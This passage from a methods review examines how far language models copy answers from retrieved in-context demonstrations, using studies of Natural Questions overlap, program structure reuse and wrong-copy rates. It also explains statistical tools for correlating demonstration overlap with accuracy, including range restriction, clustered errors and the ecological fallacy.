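Luo and colleagues tested whether retrieval had helped PaLM merely by showing it the right answer. They measured how often PaLM could have copied the gold answer from the demonstration, using the majority answer when there were several demonstrations.

| Dataset | Chance | One demonstration, BM25 | One demonstration, GTR | Several, BM25 | Several, GTR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
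| ANLI (three labels) | 33.3% | 33.3% | 34.8% | 31.4% | 32.3% |
| StrategyQA (yes or no) | 50.0% | 48.8% | 47.8% | 47.3% | 48.3% |
| AQuA (five options) | 20.0% | 22.8% | 24.0% | 26.0% | 22.1% |
| GSM8K (a number) | 0% | 1.4% | 1.0% | 1.8% | 1.1% |
| Natural Questions (free text) | 0% | 9.0% | 12.0% | 8.7% | 11.1% |

On ANLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, and on StrategyQA, the labels of retrieved demonstrations were no better than guesses, so PaLM would have gained nothing by copying them. On AQuA, a set of algebra problems, the labels were slightly better than chance. But AQuA's answers are option letters, and "C" stands for something different in every problem, so we can conclude little from a matching letter.

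The 0% chance level for GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, is slightly too low because some numbers are common answers. If ten numbers were each the answer to 3% of the problems, two unrelated problems would share one of those answers 0.9% of the time. The 1% to 2% overlap on GSM8K may therefore be largely coincidence.

In Natural Questions, by contrast, most of the demonstrations that contained the gold answer seem to have been paraphrases of the query. GTR's top demonstration had the gold answer for 433 queries, and in the 100 cases that Luo and colleagues inspected, most demonstrations asked the same question in other words. *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets* (Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel, 2020) had already found many such duplicates. The dataset's creators had split its questions at random into training and test sets without removing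 paraphrases. As a result, 63.6% of the test answers also occur in the training set, and 32.5% of a sample of test questions have a paraphrase there with the same answer. One pair is "who plays max voice in a goofy movie" and "who does max voice in a goofy movie". Of 100 duplicates that Lewis and colleagues examined, 81 differed by only a word or two.

They also tested a program that looks up the most similar training question and returns its answer. It correctly answered 69.4% of the questions with a duplicate, 7.0% of those where only the answer recurred, and none of the rest. Nearly all its correct answers came from duplicates. Copying is a good way to answer duplicates, but this makes them useless for testing whether a model generalises.

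The overlap figures also put a ceiling on copying. A correct answer can be a copy of a whole demonstrated answer only if the gold answer stands in the prompt. With one demonstration from GTR, PaLM's accuracy on Natural Questions was 37.8%, which gives:

share of correct answers that are copies ≤ 11.99 ÷ 37.8 = 31.7%

Copying whole answers thus explains at most 12.0 of PaLM's 37.8 points, or about a third of its correct answers. The true share is probably lower, because PaLM may have got some of the overlapping questions wrong and already known the answers to others. The same calculation gives 0.99 ÷ 57.7, or 1.7%, for GSM8K. For ANLI it gives 34.75 ÷ 54.0, or 64%, but only because a third of all queries overlap by chance, so this upper bound is informative only when there are many possible answers.

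It also covers only whole answers that appear in the demonstrations' answers. It leaves out answers that appear in a demonstration's question, as "Olympia" did for GPT-3, and reasoning that the model reuses with new numbers. The prompt must contain only one demonstration. With several demonstrations, PaLM's accuracy was 43.9%. The majority vote was right 11.1% of the time, but it misses gold answers that only a minority of the demonstrations contain.

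Other studies found about twice as much overlap on the same test set. Lewis and colleagues' lookup program scored 26.7% with embeddings and 22.2% with word matching, and a similar lookup by Liu and colleagues scored 24.0%. The encoders differed, and the pools or the rules for matching answers may have differed too. Lewis and colleagues ignored capitals, punctuation and articles when matching answers. The ceiling of a third is therefore specific to the examples GTR selected and to the way Luo and colleagues counted matches.

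The study by Liu and colleagues also shows that accuracy need not improve much when many answers could be copied. On Natural Questions, the nearest demonstrations raised GPT-3's accuracy by 11.4 points over random ones, less than half of what lookup alone scored. On TriviaQA, lookup scored 26.2%, yet GPT-3 did slightly worse with the ten nearest demonstrations (57.5%) than with ten random ones (59.2%). Presumably GPT-3 could already produce most of the answers that it could have copied.

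### Reused answers and reused structures

When the output is a program, a model can reuse the structure of a program in a demonstration and change the details, which a count of identical answers would miss. Rubin, Herzig and Berant (2021), in *Learning To Retrieve Prompts for In-Context Learning*, counted both kinds of reuse. They trained a retriever in much the same way as Luo and colleagues later did, and examined the outputs of GPT-Neo, a model with 2.7 billion weights. The choice of demonstrations mattered on MTOP, a set of commands to a digital assistant, where GPT-Neo got 7.3% right with random demonstrations, 52.9% with BM25 and 64.2% with the trained retriever.

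Exact copying, in their definition, means that the output is identical to the output of a demonstration. Abstract copying means that the two have the same structure. To test for it, they replace every stretch of the program that also appears in the user's request with a placeholder, and then compare what remains. In simplified notation, the program for "call Zoey's wife" is:

> call(contact(related to = Zoey, relation = wife))

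With the placeholders it becomes:

> call(contact(related to = ___, relation = ___))

A demonstration for "call Ben's sister" would reduce to the same structure, so the correct program for Zoey's wife would count as an abstract copy even though it appears nowhere in the prompt.

The table below gives their results for MTOP and two other datasets. The task in BREAK is to list the steps needed to answer a complex question, and SMCalFlow contains requests about calendars, weather, places and people. The points column shows how much matching outputs contribute to overall accuracy, calculated as their share of all outputs multiplied by their accuracy.

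| Dataset and kind of match | Outputs that match | Accuracy if they match | Accuracy if they don't | Points from matches | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BREAK, exact | 10.4% | 55.1% | 29.7% | 5.7 | 32.3% |
| BREAK, structure | 41.1% | 58.0% | 14.5% | 23.8 | 32.3% |
| MTOP, exact | 25.3% | 77.3% | 59.7% | 19.6 | 64.2% |
| MTOP, structure | 84.5% | 71.6% | 23.4% | 60.5 | 64.2% |
| SMCalFlow, exact | 60.2% | 62.5% | 42.4% | 37.6 | 54.5% |
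| SMCalFlow, structure | 81.2% | 62.4% | 20.6% | 50.7 | 54.5% |

How much GPT-Neo copied depends heavily on how copying is defined. On MTOP, outputs identical to a demonstration account for 19.6 of the 64.2 points of accuracy, or 31% of the correct answers. Outputs that share a demonstration's structure account for 60.5 points, or 94%. The difference of about 41 points comes from programs that combine a demonstrated structure with new details. These are partly copied and partly generalised, since GPT-Neo had to work out where each new name belongs. It also produced some correct programs with a structure that no demonstration had. These make up less than 4 points of accuracy on MTOP, but Rubin and colleagues take them as evidence of some generalisation to new structures.

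On MTOP, outputs that reused a structure from the prompt were correct 71.6% of the time, compared with 23.4% for other outputs. This 48-point gap does not measure the effect of copying on accuracy, because common, simple requests are both easier and more likely to have their structure in the prompt. The counting method widens the gap further, since it counts any correct output as a copy whenever the gold structure is in the prompt.

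A model that builds every program from scratch, without copying, could still show an accuracy gap as large as the one on MTOP. Suppose such a model handles 80 common requests whose correct structures are in the prompt and 20 rare requests whose correct structures are not. It gets 60 of the common requests and 5 of the rare ones right. Of its 20 errors on common requests, 12 also have a structure found in some demonstration, simply because those structures are common. So do 8 of its 15 errors on rare requests. In total, 80 outputs match a demonstrated structure, and 60 of them (75%) are right. Of the 20 that don't match, 5 (25%) are right.

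Rubin and colleagues also looked at which demonstrations the matching structures came from. On BREAK, the structures came mostly from the demonstrations that the retriever ranked highest. This may partly reflect the method, which credits the highest-ranked demonstration when several have the same structure. The prompts also placed the most similar demonstration right before the query, so the pattern could be due to similarity or to position.

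### Agreement with a nearest-neighbour classifier

Another approach compares a model's answers with those of a program that can only copy. Narnoli and Surdeanu (2026), in *The Alchemy of Thought*, retrieved up to 30 demonstrations for each query and gave the same ones to three language models and to simple classifiers. Their nearest-neighbour classifier takes a majority vote, returning the most common label among the retrieved demonstrations. The six datasets cover news topics, offensive language, film reviews and the detection of machine-written text.

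They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

It is 1 when two sets of answers are identical and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance. The figures below are for GPT-4o-mini with ten demonstrations.

| Dataset | Accuracy of the vote | Accuracy of GPT-4o-mini | κ between them |
|---|---|---|---|
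| AG News | 88% | 89% | 0.87 |
| News Category | 82% | 87% | 0.67 |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 72% | 92% | 0.44 |
| Implicit Prompts (offensive language) | 78% | 78% | 0.33 |
| SemEval-2019 (offensive language) | 46% | 70% | 0.30 |
| AuTexTification (machine-written text) | 59% | 58% | 0.09 |

The vote and the model can be equally accurate without behaving the same way. On AuTexTification, they had almost the same accuracy but agreed hardly more often than expected by chance. On Implicit Prompts, both scored 78%, but the vote's score came partly from favouring "offensive", the label of most examples in that dataset.

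High agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks, because two accurate methods have to agree on most questions. AG News has four topics. If the vote and GPT-4o-mini made their errors independently, both would be right on 0.88 × 0.89, or 78.3%, of the articles, and they would make the same mistake on another 0.4%. With chance agreement at 25%, kappa would be 0.72. The observed kappa of 0.87 corresponds to agreement on about 90% of the articles, so only about 12 percentage points of agreement need further explanation. The model may have relied on the neighbours' labels for those articles. Some of the articles may also be ambiguous or wrongly labelled, so any method would tend to get them "wrong" in the same way.

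Narnoli and Surdeanu attribute the differences between datasets to how relevant the demonstrations were. A human annotator judged the demonstrations for 50 queries per dataset, and average relevance correlated with kappa at 0.56 with one demonstration, 0.73 with ten and 0.80 with twenty. They conclude that language models behave much like the classifier when demonstrations are relevant and fall back on what they know from training when they aren't, but they note that the correlation doesn't establish a causal link. Each correlation also rests on only six datasets, so even 0.80 falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

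An earlier result shows that the classifier's success is weak evidence of how the model reaches its answers. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-3 three retrieved demonstrations for each film review in a sentiment test. With a general-purpose encoder, the vote of the retrieved labels was right 50.2% of the time, about chance, but GPT-3 was right 92.0% of the time. With an encoder trained on sentiment, the vote was right 92.5% of the time and GPT-3 93.4%. Copying labels could explain nearly every correct answer with the sentiment encoder, but GPT-3 did almost as well with the general-purpose one, when the labels were useless, so it evidently didn't need them.

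Narnoli and Surdeanu suggest replacing the language model with the classifier, which takes less compute, when relevant demonstrations are available. This only requires the two to produce similar outputs, even if they do so in different ways.

### Wrong copies

Errors are better evidence of copying than correct answers are. A correct answer that matches a demonstration could come from copying, applying a rule or recall, but a wrong answer that matches one is much harder to explain without copying. Suppose a model that isn't copying would spread its errors evenly over about 50 plausible answers. The chance that an error matches a particular demonstration's answer is then about 2%. If the model is copying that demonstration, the chance is close to 100%, which makes the match about fifty times more likely.

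Ali, Wolf and Titov (2024), in *Mitigating Copy Bias in In-Context Learning through Neuron Pruning*, define a copying error as a wrong answer that is also the answer of a demonstration. In the vowel-counting task, if the demonstrations are "New York" (2) and "Lyon" (1), an answer of 1 or 2 for "Florida" (3) would be a copying error. The wrong-copy rate follows directly:

wrong-copy rate = errors that reproduce a demonstrated item ÷ all errors

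In the example of 100 queries at the start of this section, the wrong-copy rate is 16 wrong copies ÷ 50 errors, or 32%. It also helps to report wrong copies as a share of all queries, here 16%, because the two measures can move in opposite directions. If a better model made 10 errors and 6 were wrong copies, the wrong-copy rate would rise to 60%, while wrong copies would fall to 6% of all queries.

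Ali and colleagues tested GPT2-Small, BLOOM-560M and OPT-1.3B on three simple tasks: changing letters to lower case, forming plurals and turning verbs into their "-ing" form. Most of the errors were copying errors, which the researchers reduced by disabling neurons that promote copying. All three models were small and old even in 2024, but some newer models also tend to copy. Yang and colleagues found that about a third of 17 models tend to give the copied answer when it conflicts with the rule.

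The wrong-copy rate needs a baseline too. In a two-label task, if the prompt shows both labels, every error that is a valid label counts as a "copy". Vowel counting has nearly the same problem, because most counts are small numbers and a model that miscounts will often give one that appears in the prompt. Comparing the same errors with another query's demonstrations estimates how often such matches happen by chance. The choice of demonstrations can still mislead, because a similar question may have the same answer that a model that gets the query wrong would give anyway.

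For tasks with few labels, a researcher can instead measure copying from one position in the prompt. *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?* (Rostami, 2026) defines the copy rate, for models that take both images and text, as the share of predictions equal to the label of the latest demonstration. One of the models, Qwen2-VL-2B, sorted photographs into four equally common classes with 94% accuracy when it had no demonstrations. With a single correctly labelled demonstration, its accuracy fell to 43%, and 83% of its answers repeated that demonstration's label.

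If the demonstration and the query are drawn independently, they belong to the same class about a quarter of the time. A perfect model would therefore have a copy rate of about 25%, so at most about 25 points of the 83% copy rate can be correct answers, and the other 58 or so must be errors. Qwen2-VL-2B made errors on 57% of the queries, so practically all of its errors were copies of the demonstration's answer.

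The same figures give a rough estimate of how often the model copied. Correcting for chance as kappa does gives (0.83 − 0.25) ÷ 0.75, or about 77%. A model that copied 77% of the time and otherwise kept its original 94% accuracy would score 0.77 × 0.25 + 0.23 × 0.94, or about 41%. This is close to the observed 43%, so copying alone is enough to explain the fall, though the fit is only approximate because each test had few queries. Rostami also shuffled the demonstrations' labels, and accuracy hardly changed, which suggests that the model responded more to the presence of a label than to whether it was correct.

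Wrong copies can also be calculated for text, using the results of Rubin and colleagues. On SMCalFlow, 60.2% of GPT-Neo's outputs were identical to a demonstration's program, and 37.5% of those were wrong. Wrong copies were therefore 22.6% of all outputs, and the overall error rate was 45.5%, so about half of the errors were complete programs from the prompt. The share of errors was 16% on MTOP and 7% on BREAK. Some of these matches may be coincidences between common programs. Structural matches are less useful here, because an output can have the right structure and be wrong only in a name or a date.

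### Removing the overlap in advance

Test designers can also keep the correct answer out of the prompt, so that copying a whole answer from it is always an error. *CME-SpectrumBench* (Wong, Tennyson and colleagues, 2026) does this for 190 questions about simulated measurements of materials. Almost every prompt gives three solved examples and then a new dataset, and the model must infer the method of analysis from the examples. In preliminary tests, models sometimes returned an example's answer instead of analysing the new data, so Wong and colleagues made sure that no example had the same answer as the question.

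With numerical answers, avoiding identical values isn't always enough. This test gives partial credit according to the distance between the model's answer *x* and the true value *x*₀:

score = γ² ÷ [(*x* − *x*₀)² + γ²]

The tolerance γ for energies is 0.003 electronvolts. A copied energy would earn half the credit if it were 0.003 electronvolts from the true value, and a tenth if it were 0.009 away. In the sample question that Wong and colleagues print, the example answers are 2.71, 15.98 and 8.01 electronvolts. With values so far apart, a copied answer would probably score almost nothing.

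Removing overlap works less well for existing datasets. Excluding queries whose answers recur in the pool also removes the most common answers, such as countries and public figures, so the remaining queries may be harder for reasons unrelated to copying. The method does not work at all for classification, because a prompt that never shows the gold label misrepresents the set of possible answers, and a model could learn to choose whichever label is missing.

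## Calculating the correlation between overlap and accuracy

The correlation between overlap and accuracy measures whether a model is right more often when the demonstrations overlap more with the query. This is broader than a count of copied answers, which shows what the model may have reused. To calculate the correlation, a researcher chooses the unit of observation and the outcome, plots accuracy against overlap, and computes a coefficient with a confidence interval.

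### Choosing the unit and the outcome

The unit of analysis is usually the query, because most retrievers build a new prompt for each one. Each query has one overlap score and one answer, which is either right or wrong. If a researcher tests the same set of demonstrations on many queries, the unit can instead be that set, with its average overlap and accuracy across those queries. A dataset can also be the unit, but a correlation across datasets is a different quantity, for reasons given at the end of this section.

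Accuracy per prompt is often noisy. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Is Not Useful*, studied a robot-control model that receives recorded demonstrations as context. For each of seven tasks, they drew 60 random sets of five demonstrations, ran the robot ten times with each set, and correlated the sets' visual similarity to the test scenes with their success rates. If the true success rate is 60%, ten attempts give an estimate with a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points. This noise could account for 73% to 100% of the variance in success rate between sets. Even at 73%, the observed correlation would be only about half the correlation with the true success rates (√0.27 = 0.52), so the low average they found, 0.10, may be an underestimate.

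The outcome can be raw accuracy or gain. Raw accuracy suits a researcher who wants to predict where the model will make mistakes. Gain is better for testing whether demonstrations help more when they overlap more with the query, because it subtracts the model's accuracy without demonstrations. With one answer per condition, a query's gain is 1 if the demonstrations turned a wrong answer into a right one, −1 if they did the reverse, and 0 otherwise.

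Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends the same query-by-query subtraction for comparing two models, because it removes variation in difficulty that both scores share. Miller also recommends averaging several answers to each query. If the queries are spread evenly from easy to hard, averaging two answers per query instead of one reduces the variance of the average score by a third, and averaging four reduces it by half. The reduction can't exceed two-thirds, however many answers are averaged.

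### An example with 400 queries

Suppose a model answers 240 of 400 queries correctly, or 60%. To keep the arithmetic simple, every query has one of five overlap scores.

| Overlap | Queries | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 65 | 28 | 43% |
| 0.3 | 100 | 52 | 52% |
| 0.5 | 110 | 67 | 61% |
| 0.7 | 76 | 54 | 71% |
| 0.9 | 49 | 39 | 80% |

Plotting these accuracies before calculating the correlation shows whether the relation is roughly linear, as it is here, and whether it depends on a few queries at one end. Each point needs its own confidence interval. *Position* (2025), a paper on error bars for language model tests, advises against the textbook interval for fewer than a few hundred data points, and no row of the table has that many. The Wilson interval suits small samples better, and for the last row it runs from 66% to 89%.

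The average overlap is 0.52 for correct answers (*M*₁) and 0.40 for incorrect ones (*M*₀). The standard deviation of overlap over all queries, *S*, is 0.25, and the share of correct answers, *p*, is 0.6. The correlation is then:

r = (*M*₁ − *M*₀) × √[*p* × (1 − *p*)] ÷ *S* = 0.12 × 0.490 ÷ 0.25 = 0.235

The usual 95% interval relies on Fisher's transformation, which makes the sampling distribution of a correlation roughly normal:

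z = ½ × ln[(1 + r) ÷ (1 − r)] = 0.240

The standard error of z is 1 ÷ √(*n* − 3), which is 0.050 for 400 queries. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives 0.141 and 0.338, and converting these back gives an interval for r from 0.14 to 0.33.

Accuracy nearly doubles from the first row of the table to the last, but the correlation is only 0.24 because individual answers are either right or wrong and so vary widely around any average. It therefore helps to report the slope as well, which in this example is 4.6 percentage points of accuracy per 0.10 of overlap.

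*Improved procedures and computer programs for equivalence assessment of correlation coefficients* explains that Fisher's interval assumes the two quantities have a joint normal distribution. A right-or-wrong outcome cannot meet that condition. A simple check is to bootstrap the data, which means drawing 400 queries from the 400 at random with replacement, recalculating r, and repeating this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form an interval that doesn't need the assumption. In an example from *Better Ways to Improve Standards in Brain-Behavior Correlation Analysis*, with 17 data points and a correlation of 0.49, the formula gave an interval of 0.01 to 0.79, but the bootstrap gave −0.19 to 0.87 because outliers had distorted the correlation.

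### Which coefficient to use

The calculation above gives the *point-biserial correlation*, which suits a numerical overlap score and a yes-or-no outcome. It equals *Pearson's correlation* with correct answers coded as 1 and incorrect ones as 0. Pearson's correlation measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, and also suits averaged answers, gains and graded scores such as BLEU.

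*Spearman's correlation* applies Pearson's formula to ranks instead of values. It detects any consistent rise or fall, even if it doesn't follow a straight line. A few extreme scores affect it less than they affect Pearson's, so it is a better choice for skewed measures such as BM25 totals. In the example, the relation is almost straight, and Spearman's correlation is also about 0.23.

None of these coefficients can take other properties of the query into account. *Logistic regression* can, by modelling the probability *P* of a correct answer:

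ln[*P* ÷ (1 − *P*)] = b₀ + b₁ × overlap + b₂ × query length + b₃ × item frequency + b₄ × accuracy without demonstrations

The coefficient b₁ describes how the odds of a correct answer change with overlap among queries that are alike in the other three respects. In the example, b₁ is about 2.0 when overlap is the only predictor, so an extra 0.10 of overlap multiplies the odds by e^0.2, or about 1.22. That would raise a 60% chance of a correct answer to about 65%.

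Each control removes a different alternative explanation. Long queries have more items to cover and more chances for error. Common items are more likely to appear in demonstrations, and the model probably knows them better from training. Accuracy without demonstrations is the most direct available measure of how hard the query is for that model. If a linear regression includes this control, the coefficient for overlap is also the same whether the outcome is raw accuracy or gain.

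Prompt length may need a control too, because its effect could be mistaken for an effect of similarity. *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026) looked at settings in which demonstrations did worse than a plain request to reason step by step, and found that replacing random demonstrations with retrieved ones lowered accuracy from 68.1% to 26.5%. Using fewer retrieved demonstrations, so that the prompt was as long as it had been with random ones, restored accuracy to about 68.1%.

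It also helps to report how much additional variation in accuracy overlap explains once the controls are in the model. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) uses models' assessments of themselves to predict whether their answers are correct. For each assessment, it reports the coefficient after controlling for length and the additional variation explained. It also repeats the analysis with outside ratings of difficulty as the control.

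### When the retriever narrows the range

The correlation between overlap and accuracy depends both on how strongly accuracy responds to overlap and on how much overlap varies. Researchers who study admission tests have long called this effect range restriction. A university can compare test scores with later grades only for the students it admitted, whose scores are all fairly high, so the correlation is lower than it would be among all applicants. *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test* notes that the psychologist Cyril Burt had called it a "time-honoured fallacy" to judge an entrance examination by how well it ranks the candidates who were admitted.

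A retriever can have the same effect by giving nearly every query demonstrations with high overlap. Suppose the standard deviation of overlap in the example falls from 0.25 to 0.10, while each additional 0.10 still goes with 4.6 points of accuracy. With *u* as the ratio of the new standard deviation to the old one, 0.4, the correlation becomes:

r = *u* × 0.235 ÷ √[1 + 0.235² × (*u*² − 1)] = 0.094 ÷ 0.976 = 0.096

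With 400 queries, the interval for the correlation now runs from −0.002 to 0.19, which just includes zero. Correct and incorrect answers differ in average overlap by only 0.02, compared with 0.12 before. Accuracy depends on overlap exactly as much as before, but a researcher might conclude from these results that overlap doesn't matter. The slope is still 4.6 points, though its interval has widened from 2.7–6.5 to about 0–9.3. Estimating the slope as precisely as before would take about 2,500 queries.

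Thorndike's formula reverses the calculation. Pfaffel, Kollmayer and colleagues (2016), in *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions*, write it in terms of the restricted standard deviation *s* and the unrestricted one *S*:

corrected r = (*S* ÷ *s*) × r ÷ √[1 + r² × (*S*² ÷ *s*² − 1)]

With inputs of 0.096, 0.10 and 0.25, the formula gives 0.235. Such corrections are standard in admissions research, and *Predictive validity of admission tests and educational attainment on preclinical academic performance* notes that the *Standards for educational and psychological testing* include them. But the formula holds only under assumptions that a retrieval study may not meet.

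The formula requires the relation between overlap and accuracy to be a straight line over the whole range, including levels of overlap that the retriever never produced. It also requires the scatter around the line to be the same everywhere. Right-or-wrong answers break this second condition, because their variance is 0.24 where accuracy is 60% and only 0.05 where it is 95%. Pfaffel and colleagues ran simulations with outcomes that were naturally yes or no, and compared the formula with multiple imputation, which fills in the missing outcomes several times from a logistic regression and averages the results. The formula's mean squared error was 2 to 10 times that of imputation. When only a tenth of the cases had outcomes, both methods underestimated the correlation, imputation by more.

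The formula also assumes that demonstrations were selected directly on the overlap measure used in the correlation. If a retriever ranks demonstrations by BM25 and the researcher measures target overlap, the selection is indirect. A second formula covers that case, but it also requires the correlations of the BM25 score with target overlap and with accuracy.

Finally, the researcher needs to know *S*, which depends on the choice of reference population. *Does IQ Really Predict Job Performance?* identifies this choice as the main problem in studies of job applicants. In a retrieval study, *S* could be the spread of overlap with random demonstrations from the same pool, but a mixture of random and retrieved demonstrations would give a different *S* and therefore a different corrected correlation.

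The correction also can't recover lost precision. Applying the formula to both ends of the restricted interval gives a range from about 0 to 0.44. Running some of the queries with lower-ranked demonstrations, so that overlap varies, is more informative than applying a correction formula.

### Ceilings, floors and curves

A very easy or very hard dataset similarly hides a relation. If the model in the example got 95% of the queries right, with the same difference of 0.12 in average overlap and the same standard deviation, r would be only 0.10. Gain is also limited, because a query that the model already answers correctly cannot improve. *Easier to Judge than to Find* (2026) used a classifier to pick out easy queries in a sentiment test. On these queries, a model's accuracy without demonstrations was about 99% of its accuracy with them, which leaves almost no gain for overlap to predict.

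One remedy is to screen tasks in advance. Li and colleagues included a task only if the robot succeeded between 25% and 85% of the time when it had all of its demonstrations. Of 73 candidate tasks in one collection, 57 were too hard, 4 were too easy and 12 qualified. The results then apply only to tasks of medium difficulty.

Another remedy is to calculate the correlation separately at each level of difficulty. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) did this for features of a model's written reasoning, such as its length. For Claude 3.7, it found no significant correlation with accuracy over all the questions in a science test, but it did find one among the questions in the test's "Hard Graduate" group.

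Pearson's and Spearman's correlations can both miss a relationship that rises and then falls. Suppose accuracy is 50% at an overlap of 0.2, 80% at 0.5 and 50% again at 0.8, with equally many queries at each level. Both correlations are then exactly zero, although accuracy varies by 30 points with overlap. The curve is easy to see in a plot, and a regression can capture it if the researcher enters the levels of overlap as separate categories or adds a squared term. If the answer needs every item, accuracy may jump only at full coverage, and the full-coverage indicator is then a better predictor than the coverage score.

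### When queries share demonstrations

The intervals so far treat the 400 queries as independent. Suppose instead that the researcher used 20 fixed prompts for 20 queries each. An unusually helpful or confusing prompt affects all 20 of its queries, so they carry less information than 20 unrelated ones. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022), in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, give the factor by which this increases the variance of an estimate, for groups of equal size:

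1 + (*M* − 1) × ρ

*M* is the number of observations per group, and ρ is the correlation between the contributions that two observations from the same group make to the estimate. With *M* = 20 and a ρ of only 0.1, the variance is 2.9 times as large and the standard error is 1.7 times as large, which widens the interval in the example from 0.14–0.33 to 0.07–0.39.

The effect can be even larger on real tests. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Miller calculated a standard error of 0.44 points on it when treating the questions as independent and 1.34 points when grouping them by passage. Several answers to the same query also form a group, as do paraphrases of one question.

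The bootstrap can take groups into account by resampling whole groups. *Nonparametric bootstrap methods for interval estimation* describes the procedure for repeated medical tests on the same animals. For the 20 prompts, each repetition draws 20 prompts at random with replacement, takes all of their queries, and calculates the correlation. A prompt drawn twice contributes its queries twice. After at least a thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the correlations form the interval.

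The method can also be used with logistic regression, but MacKinnon and colleagues warn that little is known about its accuracy there and that it can be badly wrong in either direction. There is also no safe minimum number of groups. They say the standard formula for grouped data can be fairly reliable with 20 groups in very favourable cases and unreliable with 200 in others, especially if a few groups are much larger than the rest.

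Retrieved demonstrations make queries harder to group, because two prompts may share only some of their demonstrations. Query A may share one demonstration with query B and a different one with query C. Linking all such queries can put most of the dataset in a single group, leaving almost no other groups to resample. An alternative is a regression with separate terms for several overlapping groupings. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026) fits a logistic model of this kind, in which each answer belongs to a model, a question template and a language. A similar analysis of overlap could include a term for each query's top-ranked demonstration and another for its template.

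If the researcher tests every query with several prompts, including a separate constant for each query in the regression removes all fixed differences in difficulty between queries. The coefficient for overlap then depends only on differences between prompts for the same query. *Disentangling Language Roles in Multilingual LLM Task Execution* (2026) uses such constants for its test items and models, and clusters the standard errors by item.

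### Trying many measures on one dataset

A researcher who tries several definitions of overlap, with and without stop words and for two outcomes, can easily end up with 20 correlations. If no real relation existed and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one being significant at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. *PaRaDe* (2023), an early study of ranking search results with language models, tried 100 random demonstrations, one per prompt, and found a significant correlation between similarity and ranking quality only 5% of the time, the rate expected by chance if the two were unrelated.

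Holm's correction limits the risk of even one false finding. It compares the smallest of *m* p-values with 0.05 ÷ *m*, the next with 0.05 ÷ (*m* − 1), and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict and limits the expected share of false findings among those it accepts. It finds the largest rank *k* whose p-value is at most 0.05 × *k* ÷ *m* and accepts all results up to that rank. Suppose five measures have p-values of 0.004, 0.011, 0.020, 0.045 and 0.30. Four are significant without correction, three with Benjamini–Hochberg and two with Holm.

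Either method works only if *m* includes every measure the researcher tried. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, therefore applies either correction to all the comparisons it runs, not just those a user might report. Alternatively, the researcher can choose the measure using one half of the queries and calculate its correlation on the other half.

### Correlations across datasets

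Correlating the average overlap and average accuracy of several datasets does not show how overlap and accuracy are related among individual queries. In *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950), Robinson demonstrated the problem with figures from the 1930 US census. The correlation between being born abroad and being illiterate was 0.118 among individuals, but the correlation between the percentage born abroad and the percentage illiterate was −0.619 across the country's nine regions. Immigrants were somewhat more likely to be illiterate, but they lived mostly in regions where illiteracy was low. Statisticians now use the term "ecological fallacy" for treating a correlation between groups as one between individuals.

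Regional totals don't show which individuals have both characteristics, so many different correlations across individuals can fit the same percentages. Robinson also found that the result depends on group size, since the second correlation was −0.526 across states.

The same reversal can happen with overlap. Suppose three datasets have average overlaps of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 and accuracies of 90%, 70% and 50%, perhaps because the last one requires long programs full of recurring symbols. The correlation across datasets is −1, but accuracy within each dataset could still rise by 5 points for each additional 0.10 of overlap.

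Combining all the queries in one analysis does not solve the problem. If the datasets are equally large and overlap has a standard deviation of 0.10 within each, accuracy in the combined data *falls* by 5 points for each 0.10 increase in overlap, because most of the variation in overlap is between datasets. The researcher has to calculate the correlation within each dataset and average the results, or give each dataset its own constant in the regression.

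Differences between tasks can also create a strong positive correlation. When Li and colleagues replaced a task's demonstrations with those of another task, the robot's success rate on the tasks it had trained on fell from 87.9% to 1.7%. So a similarity score that only identifies the right task could predict success very well across a mix of matching and mismatched prompts, even if it hardly predicts success among prompts for a single task.

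Correlations across datasets are also very imprecise, because each dataset counts as one observation. For example, the correlation of 0.80 that Narnoli and Surdeanu found across six datasets has a 95% confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.98.

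## What published correlations have found

Most published correlations between overlap and performance come from machine translation, where every translation gets a graded score and the words a sentence shares with the demonstrations are easy to count. The coefficients range from about zero to 0.93. Much of that spread comes from differences in the unit of analysis, which may be a whole prompt design, one demonstration or one sentence.

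### Strong correlations between prompt designs

The highest correlation coefficients are for translation involving Kalamang, a language with about 130 speakers in eastern Indonesia. Tanzer and colleagues, who introduced a Kalamang translation test in 2024, had suggested that a language model could learn to translate the language from a 500-page grammar book in the prompt. The book explains the grammar and gives more than 1,000 example sentences with English translations. In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) compared 17 set-ups to find out whether the explanations or the examples helped. Sixteen used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to translate, and the other used a word-for-word dictionary lookup.

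For each set-up they measured target coverage, here the share of distinct words in the correct translations that appeared anywhere in the prompt. They correlated it with quality on 100 test sentences, using chrF++, a 100-point score for the character sequences and words that a translation shares with a reference. The correlation was 0.92 into Kalamang and 0.93 into English. Some of the results into Kalamang were:

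| What the prompt contained | Coverage | chrF++ |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 0% | 11.0 |
| The book's explanations only | 35.0% | 22.6 |
| The book's examples only | 41.4% | 30.8 |
| The whole book | 45.7% | 34.4 |
| The examples as plain sentence pairs | 46.3% | 26.6 |
| Five sentence pairs retrieved for each word | 46.3% | 38.9 |
| Plain pairs, a word list and 400 further pairs | 75.1% | 40.7 |

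In a linear fit to all 17 results, the score rises by about 3.7 points for every 10 percentage points of coverage. Explanations alone scored 8.2 points below examples alone, although the difference in coverage would predict a gap of only 2.4 points. A Kalamang word evidently helps less in an explanation than in a translated sentence.

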